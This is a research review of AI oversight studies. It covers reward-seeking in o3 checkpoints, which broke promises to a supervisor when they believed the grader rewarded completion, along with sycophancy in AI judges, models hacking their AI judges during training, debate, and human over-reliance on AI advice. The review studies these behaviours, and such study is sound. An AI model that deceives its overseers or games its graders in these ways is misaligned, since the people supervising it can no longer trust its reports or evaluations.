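Højmark and colleagues then applied the measure to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that taught o3 its capabilities. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

Averaged across the tasks, the estimated probability that the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints was essentially 1. For the three pairs without the grader, the probabilities that the gap grew were 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98. At least one of those gaps probably grew too, but by much less.

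The trend varied by task. On the short Python tasks, the grader's advantage almost certainly grew against every opponent. On a set of more realistic programming exercises, the probability that it grew ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. On a test that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but can get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

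| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds gaps come from these rates:

early: log(0.40 / 0.60) − log(0.24 / 0.76) ≈ −0.405 + 1.153 ≈ 0.75

late: log(0.87 / 0.13) − log(0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 1.901 + 2.314 ≈ 4.2

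Reversing the preferences therefore changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded completion made little difference, perhaps because the checkpoint already expected graders to do so. The copy that learned its grader rewarded honesty changed much more, and mostly kept its promise even though the leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint became more honest in both versions, possibly because all the documents discussed honesty and promises.

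A second scenario, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, showed the same pattern of a small gap early and a large one late. Because the model's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, a developer who tested only the copy that kept its promise 91% of the time would have found it fairly trustworthy.

### How far the results go

None of the o3 checkpoints had been through safety training, so 87% is not an estimate for the o3 that OpenAI released. The released gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader, by 33 points, before anyone trained it to hack, but Kimi K2.5 barely favoured it. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training could teach a reward-seeker what graders want to see without changing what it aims for, but they did not test this. The upward trend comes from a single training run.

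Opposing preferences reduce belief transfer but don't eliminate it. When the documents give the grader and users opposite preferences, a model could still infer that OpenAI's leadership shares the grader's preference, and follow the grader out of loyalty to its developer. The comparison between the grader and the leadership answers most of this objection, because there the documents give the leadership the opposite preference, and the grader's advantage still grew. The researchers accept that some authority they left out, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, might matter more than the grader.

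Poor recall is harder to rule out. Every o3 checkpoint could report the grader's preference when asked directly, but during the coding tasks their reasoning often did not mention the implanted preferences. When it did mention one, it was almost always the grader's. A checkpoint that wrote in the grader's style may not have recalled that anyone wanted the opposite, and so may not have been choosing between the two. The late checkpoint also mentioned the implanted preferences more often than the early one, which could by itself produce a rising gap.

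In one of their two replies, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only outputs whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The probability that the grader's average advantage grew was still at least 0.997 against each opponent. This helps their case, but the filter left few outputs from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of the ten tasks added to the original four. The filter also kept outputs that recalled only the grader's preference, so the result does not show that the model noticed a conflict.

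Their other reply is that what a model recalls reflects what it is trying to do. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership could name the EU law's preference only 27% of the time after learning both preferences. When they trained it on the EU documents alone, it named the law's preference every time. Of the answers about the EU law that they examined more closely, 18% recalled both preferences correctly but still gave the leadership's. This is fairly convincing, but it means the measure combines whom a model thinks about with whom it sides with. The difference may not matter much for oversight, because a model that thinks only about its grader will still write for it.

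Longer reasoning alone did not explain the trend, since the late checkpoint still favoured the grader more among outputs of similar length. The trend appeared in percentages as well as log-odds. Five repeated runs of one setting on a smaller model differed by only 4 to 6 points, although the runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

They also searched about 80,000 outputs for signs that a model suspected the implanted information was fake, and found one. The search could only find suspicions that a model put into words. More capable models may come to recognise implanted beliefs, as they already recognise suspicious prompts. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents failed to implant the belief.

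Almost all of the evidence comes from short programming tasks. The ten added tasks include scenarios about disabling monitors or sabotaging a successor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code in them. They have not yet set the grader against an authority closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide, so they cannot rule out that coding simply makes the model think of graders.

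The experiments also leave out opinions about facts, which matter most for echoing. A direct test would teach one copy of a model that graders mistakenly reward the claim that antibiotics shorten colds while its developer wants accurate answers, and teach another copy the reverse. If the copies then gave parents different advice, the model would be echoing a grader's mistake even though the prompt contained no opinion. The documents would have to make clear that the claim is false, just as Marks and colleagues' documents made clear that users did not share the reward models' tastes. Otherwise the model might come to believe that antibiotics shorten colds.

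## Experiments on AI judges that see other opinions

Developers use AI judges to rank models, reward them in training and check verdicts by people or other AI systems. A judge that abandons a correct answer when a user objects may also abandon a correct verdict when its prompt mentions a different one from someone else.

### The same argument in two settings

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked why models give way easily in conversation but do fairly well as judges, although both tasks involve choosing between conflicting answers. They gave eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, they kept questions on which another model had reasoned its way to a different answer. The tested model was right on about half of these questions, and the other model was right on the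 rest.

The tested model then received the other model's reasoning in one of two ways. The reasoning was either presented as a user's reply to the model's answer or placed next to that answer in a new prompt that asked which was more accurate. Models gave up a correct answer 45.2% of the time after a user's reply and 31.1% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. Llama 3.3 70B had the widest gap, with 80.3% after a user's reply and 43.4% side by side. GPT-4.1's rates were 23.5% and 13.4%. Only GPT-4o mini did worse as a judge, giving up 26.8% of its correct answers in conversation and 35.7% side by side.

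Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the reply contained and how casually it was phrased. The table averages the eight models.

| How the other answer reached the model | Gave up a correct answer | Replaced a wrong answer with the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Formal reply, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal reply, half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
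| Formal reply, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Casual reply, "Are you sure?" and the answer | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual reply, one point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| Casual reply, "The answer should be" and the answer | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Replies with more reasoning persuaded models more often, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. Another AI model scored 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the reply scored 0.89 points higher than the original argument when the model reading it switched, and 2.58 points lower when it did not.

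The most persuasive reply gave no reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute its persuasiveness to its casual, assertive tone. But the formal replies also included an instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account, and the casual ones apparently did not, so that instruction may explain some of the difference.

The follow-up format made models more willing to switch answers but not much better at judging when to switch. They gave up correct answers 14 percentage points more often than in the side-by-side format and corrected wrong ones 11 points more often. Because about half of the original answers were wrong, the net gain in accuracy was about 12 points in the side-by-side format and 11 in the follow-up format. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want an answer checked to present both answers in a new session. The same advice would suit a developer who wants to question an AI judge's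 verdict, although even in the side-by-side format, models chose the wrong answer over their own correct one almost a third of the time.

### Claimed majorities and cited authorities

Another test keeps both answers the same and adds a sentence about what other people think. In the antibiotics case, an AI judge comparing the two replies would also read that 90% of people prefer the one recommending antibiotics.

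In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran this test on seven ordinary AI judges and eight typed decision models (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. At the median, they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 AI judges in the study, so they could make automated judging much more common.

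In the majority test, the AI judges saw 439 pairs of answers with a statement that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse one. A separate test used 150 pairs and added an invented book reference, web link or quotation from a famous person to one answer in each pair.

Counting changed verdicts would exaggerate the effect, because some judges change their verdicts when they receive exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent every original prompt twice and calculated

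excess = CR − RR.

The consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and the robustness rate (RR) is the share that stay the same when the extra sentence is added. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the decision model Clef Flash both changed 12% of their verdicts when the extra sentence mentioned a majority. Haiku also changed 9% when the prompt was only repeated, while Clef Flash changed almost none. The extra sentence was therefore associated with an increase of 3 percentage points for Haiku and 12 for Clef Flash.

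The correction can understate an effect. Suppose the extra sentence would change 20 verdicts in 100 and chance would independently change 10. Chance would reverse 2 of the 20 changes and change 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so 26 verdicts would change in total. Subtracting the 10 expected by chance leaves only 16, not 20. The correction does not overstate an effect as long as chance changes verdicts equally often with and without the extra sentence.

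The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts for ten of the judges.

| Judge | Majority for the worse answer | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef (decision model) | 27 | 17 | 34 |
| Perplexity Decider (decision model) | 26 | 16 | 38 |
| Jev 1.13 (decision model) | 20 | 12 | 29 |
| Solar Decide (decision model) | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 13 | 7 |
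| GPT-4o | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 32 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 14 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 9 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 12 | 29 |

Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100. By this rule, a claimed majority opinion biased five of the eight decision models and none of the five ordinary judges from 2026. Current AI judges largely resist this crudest form of social pressure, but the cheaper models that might replace them often do not. Clef and Perplexity Decider were more susceptible than Qwen3.8-27B, the model both are built on, which changed only 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. The difference could come from the fine-tuning, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation, but the study was not able to separate these causes.

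The decision models behaved partly as if they were weighing the majority's opinion as evidence. A claimed majority of 90% swayed every model more than one of 60% did. In most of the study's bias tests, the models also changed mainly the verdicts they were unsure of. They reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. But even if such deference is reasonable, a developer who combines the AI verdict with a poll of users would count the poll twice if the model had already seen it.

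GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with a citation, but all the other judges penalised them. The median 2026 judge picked the better answer 67% of the time without citations, 89% when the worse answer had one and 31% when the better answer did. A developer who tested citations only on the worse answer would have concluded that they made the judges more accurate. The citations were invented and some were implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them. The experiment did not test whether judges defer to a genuine authority.

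An opinion can also influence a judge without changing its verdict. In about a fifth of the prompts with a claimed majority or a citation supporting the worse answer, the median decision model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 0.10. This would matter if a developer used the probability as a training reward.

In debate, the other opinion comes from an AI critic that gives reasons. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic improved a weak judge's verdicts on code and logic problems in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum discussion of the same experiments, the researchers say that a judge that hears only from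 the AI defending an answer may become more likely to agree with it. An AI judge can also start a debate with its own opinion, which matters when comparing AI judges with human ones.

### Agreement with no opinion in sight

Removing other people's opinions from the prompt does not make a judge independent of the model it scores. AI judges tend to favour their own outputs, a bias called self-preference, so public leaderboards that use an AI judge often exclude that judge from the ranking. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether excluding the judge is enough, since it might also favour other models that resemble it.

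Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common. The researchers therefore devised a measure of resemblance, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which compares the agreement between two models with the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce.

The observed agreement on a question is the probability that the two models pick the same option when each picks according to its own probabilities:

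Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

where the sum runs over the options o. Averaging over all questions gives c_obs. For the expected agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. If the models are independent and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options, then with k options per question

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1).

The measure is the share of the possible extra agreement that the models achieve:

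CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options, and each puts all its probability on one option. Independent models would agree on 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 52% of the questions. If these two agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy explains, and a negative value means less. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

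Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering 14 fields. Models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84.

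Accuracy could explain much of this correlation, because the judges were fairly capable, and capable models both resemble one another and deserve higher marks. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which amounts to predicting both marks and similarity from accuracy and then correlating the prediction errors. The correlation fell but stayed statistically significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three of the smaller judges. Squaring these numbers shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy leaves unexplained.

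In one case, a judge scored a model from its own family above a more accurate model from another. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%.

The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy to adjust marks for written answers, and a model that resembles the judge might write better answers than its multiple-choice score suggests. Still, the main finding is what one would expect when judges and models share errors. A judge that wrongly believes antibiotics shorten colds will give credit to any model that learned the same mistake, even if the judge neither recognises similar models nor favours them. Self-preference may partly be the extreme case, in which the model and the judge share every mistake.

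Excluding the judge from the ranking therefore removes only the model that most obviously benefits. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow. Their judges date from 2024, but newer judges also share errors.

### Panels of judges that share errors

A developer might use several AI judges, hoping to reduce the effect of any one judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models with AI judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. The judges applied written criteria to essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and dialogue.

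Rao and Callison-Burch first took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded judgements. The three ordinary AI judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate how often this would happen if errors were independent, the researchers counted how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human label. That rate was 50.3%. For Perplexity Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

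An "error" here is a disagreement with human raters. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on cases with several raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed with each other. The raters had also read fuller instructions than the judges, so all the judges may have missed the same conventions, which their own instructions left out. Both facts make it less certain that the judges were wrong, but a panel of them would still have provided little independent information.

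No jury that pooled verdicts by taking the median was clearly more accurate than the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that passed a decision model's uncertain cases to an ordinary AI judge. This saved money, but when the second judge was one of the cheaper models, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. Such a system keeps the decision model's confident verdicts, which are where the judges were most likely to share an error.

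Judges also tend to be vulnerable on the same prompts. In the experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, an added cue changed a 2026 AI judge's verdict 27% of the time when it also changed a decision model's verdict on the same prompt, and 10% of the time when it did not. A misleading sentence that sways one member of a panel is therefore more likely to sway the others.

Voting among small models has the same limit. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general reasoning, and formed panels of three from the best five. Each of these five was right about 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right about 97% of the time, but voting improved accuracy by only 0.06%. The judges were given the reference answer, so their errors probably came more from difficulty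 in matching answers to it than from shared false beliefs. Any mistakes in the automatic scoring of the judges would also look like shared errors.

Laddha and colleagues had three small judges read and criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. This lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried, whether the group combined different models or used one model at different levels of randomness.

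### Training a model against an AI judge

An AI judge's errors matter more when a model trains on its verdicts, because the model can learn to trigger them often. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. In each of 12 pairings of model and judge, the reward came from one of eight AI judges, which saw the problem and the model's solution but no answer key.

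The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings. The table shows four judges of the larger model after 150 training steps, with training on an answer key for comparison.

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
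| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

The results with the answer key show that the larger model could have learned something in the same time. The smaller model made no detectable progress even with the key, so the judges did not cause its failure to improve. But the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% when the judge was an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, and it did not collapse like this with the answer key.

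Wang also tested whether the damage depends on how capable the judge is or on how far ahead of the model it is. One planned comparison was between the smaller model paired with the 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger model paired with the 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge was further ahead in the first pairing, yet the model learned to fool it 3.5 times sooner. Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less often by the end (correlation −0.69). The gap between judge and model had a weaker, statistically uncertain correlation with how often the judge was fooled (−0.30).

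This suggests that a better judge helps more than a bigger lead, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, so the study provides little evidence about scalable oversight, where the evaluator is weaker than the model it evaluates.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often repeating the solution's steps. The judge did not change during training, so the trained model had contaminated the judge's evaluations by learning to write solutions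 that drew less scrutiny.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong and received a higher reward when the judge agreed. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with an answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The lasting accuracy is more useful than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks or know when to stop.

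Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of outcome is the default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the judge could not reason before answering, a second reply from the solver restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjects without a definite answer, judges may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or sycophantic argument.

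Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, used debate to train Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solutions became more accurate, and more so than in consultancy. But in the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to attack everything harshly, which led the judge to reject correct solutions increasingly often. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. Still, the solver kept improving while the judge got worse, so a developer could not use the judge's verdicts to measure the solver's progress, even though those verdicts had helped produce it.

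Researchers have not settled whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. Extra rounds of debate reduced overfitting to the judge, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge, but optimising the critic as well as the solver made no measurable difference. But Kenton and colleagues, who trained their models, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

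## Trials with human raters who are helped by AI

People are a useful check on AI systems partly because they make different mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters' errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's errors, while the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, correlated at 0.60. An unaided rater was therefore a more independent check on either model than the other model was. Reading the AI's advice first can reduce that independence.

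### How many of the AI's errors raters catch

A rater's overall accuracy can hide the loss. Let a be the share of items the AI gets right, q₁ the rater's accuracy on those items, and q₀ the rater's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong. Then

rater's accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀.

For oversight, q₀ matters more than q₁. A rater who copies every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will never correct the AI's errors (q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0).

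Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on 3,957 items about subjects such as deceptive AI behaviour, unsafe plans by AI agents and cultural facts. They tried two forms of help. In one, raters saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

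| Form of help | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Task divided into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Dividing the task modestly improved overall accuracy, but raters corrected about two-fifths fewer of Gemini's errors. Unaided raters also recognised more of the detailed unsafe plans (89.7%) than raters with a divided task (84.9%) or raters who saw candidate answers (81.2%).

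When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on one about emotional intelligence. They cannot have been deferring to the ranking, because they did not know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing rationale, or it may have appealed to people and the model for the same reasons.

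These comparisons are observational, and they define the AI's errors by its answers in a separate run, which may have differed from the advice a rater saw. *EduPanel* (2026) used a more controlled design. Twelve experts scored teaching videos blind and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had replaced with planted errors. The blind scores recorded each expert's opinion before the AI could influence it.

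### Raters who know the AI's answer

Psychologists have studied two biases that could make raters accept wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The two can combine if a rater accepts an AI's answer and then looks mainly for evidence that supports it.

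In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied raters who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then revised their probabilities. The researchers had already asked the model every question, and they arranged the questions so that the model had guessed correctly on three of the four each participant saw.

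Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying it. The average probability they gave to the model's guess rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

Participants were somewhat critical of the model. The chat typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's guess by about 4.5 when the guess was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. On the 192 questions where the guess was wrong, participants gave the right answer 72 times. In 20 of those cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants had drawn contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work if the model were consistently wrong.

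Half of the participants also read arguments by the model for both answers before the chat. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. They did better when the model's guess was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. A planned test of whether the arguments helped people distinguish right guesses from wrong ones found no effect. Participants who read the arguments moved less toward the model's guesses overall, so the arguments may have made them more sceptical of the model in general. Their probabilities were also slightly less well calibrated, probably because confidence in a model that is usually right tends to be justified.

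Participants in the first study spent a median of seven minutes per question with a chatbot, which is little time to check an answer. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues therefore paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, for about 20 minutes per question. For each question, all of them first read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help.

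Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. The group was small, and while two of its members beat all 106 participants in the main study, two others did worse than nearly all of them. But if the group's average is typical, the unaided researchers were the better check, because they were just as accurate without seeing the AI's opinion.

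Researching the questions made the other participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Alternatively, a misleading source could lead both GPT-4 and anyone who searches the web to the same wrong answer. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how confident people become in the same wrong answers when they have not seen an AI endorse them.

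Hiding the answer might not be enough if raters can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The person can easily predict this claim and may be inclined to believe a system that is right about most other things.

An earlier trial, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People chatting with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, participants who sent more messages were less likely to be right. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and the gap was larger in a replication. This suggests that participants simply answered when they knew and deferred to the model when they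 didn't.

That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody evaluates the model's reasoning. Suppose a person taking a four-option test is sure of 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, scoring about 48%. Suppose also that a model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers to the model whenever they are unsure, they score 72%. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person is sure of.

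The reanalysis is only suggestive, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. In the reading-comprehension half of the trial, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, so the strategy probably does not explain the gains there.

### Help with and without a verdict

The form of the advice may matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked raters to check whether single sentences from Gemini's replies were true. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual unaided raters. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%.

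The researchers used those 280 sentences to compare nine forms of help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 raters. Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI judged correctly and about 61% of those it got wrong. The table shows how each form of help changed these rates. "No clear change" means that any difference was small enough to be due to chance.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
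|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence, but no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
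| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |

Raters who saw the verdict with its evidence and reasoning gained the most when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so their overall accuracy of 69.8% was not clearly better than the unaided raters' 67.3%. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong.

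The balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, seeing its verdict and reasoning would raise raters' accuracy from about 71% to 84%, but the share of the AI's errors that they caught would still fall from about 61% to 45%.

By Bayes' rule, these rates also give the chance that the AI is correct when a rater agrees with it. Before anyone rates one of the 280 sentences, there is a 60.5% chance that the AI has judged it correctly. Agreement from an unaided rater raises this to about 74%. Agreement raises it to about 77% if the rater has seen only search results and evidence, and to about 71% if they have read the AI's verdict and reasoning. Disagreement is more informative when it comes from a rater who has read the verdict and reasoning. The chance that the AI is wrong is then 68%, compared with 58% when an unaided rater disagrees.

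Of the nine forms of help, only showing raters evidence without the AI's verdict significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). It seems plausible that people can use an AI's research and still reach their own conclusion. But with nine forms tested, one could reach significance by luck. The AI also chose which quotations to show, so it still influenced the raters.

Jain and colleagues then combined the AI's verdicts on the sentences where it was confident with a majority vote of raters on the other 280. This combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with evidence-assisted raters. However, the assisted raters worked in a later round, and some had more practice. In a third round, unaided raters had improved, and the combination reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so practice may explain much of the earlier gain. Seeing the AI's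 full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered these more experienced raters' individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Warnings and extra pay did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI. The researchers told every group with AI help that the AI could be misleading, but the groups that saw a verdict with its reasoning still over-relied on it. They also offered some raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. This raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not clearly reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the verdict and reasoning.

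The debate arm was a poor test of debate because the AI had no training in arguing for both sides. Raters were also given twice as much text as in the next longest format, so they may have ignored it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a lighter version, in which raters saw a model's two leading answers. On 122 items where the model had low confidence, accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Seeing a second answer may have prevented over-reliance, but it did not clearly help raters find the model's mistakes.

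### Debate against consultancy

Fuller tests of debate let AI systems reply to each other over several rounds. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave AI debaters a text that the judge could not see, and the debates helped human judges substantially. In consultancy, where a single AI consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used AI judges and found that when the debaters had no hidden text, debate offered little improvement over asking the judge directly.

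Later studies used judges who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

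The consultancy sessions show how much a single adviser can sway people. The table groups the sessions by whether the judge's first answer was right and which answer the consultant defended.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant defended | Sessions | Judge's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
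| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

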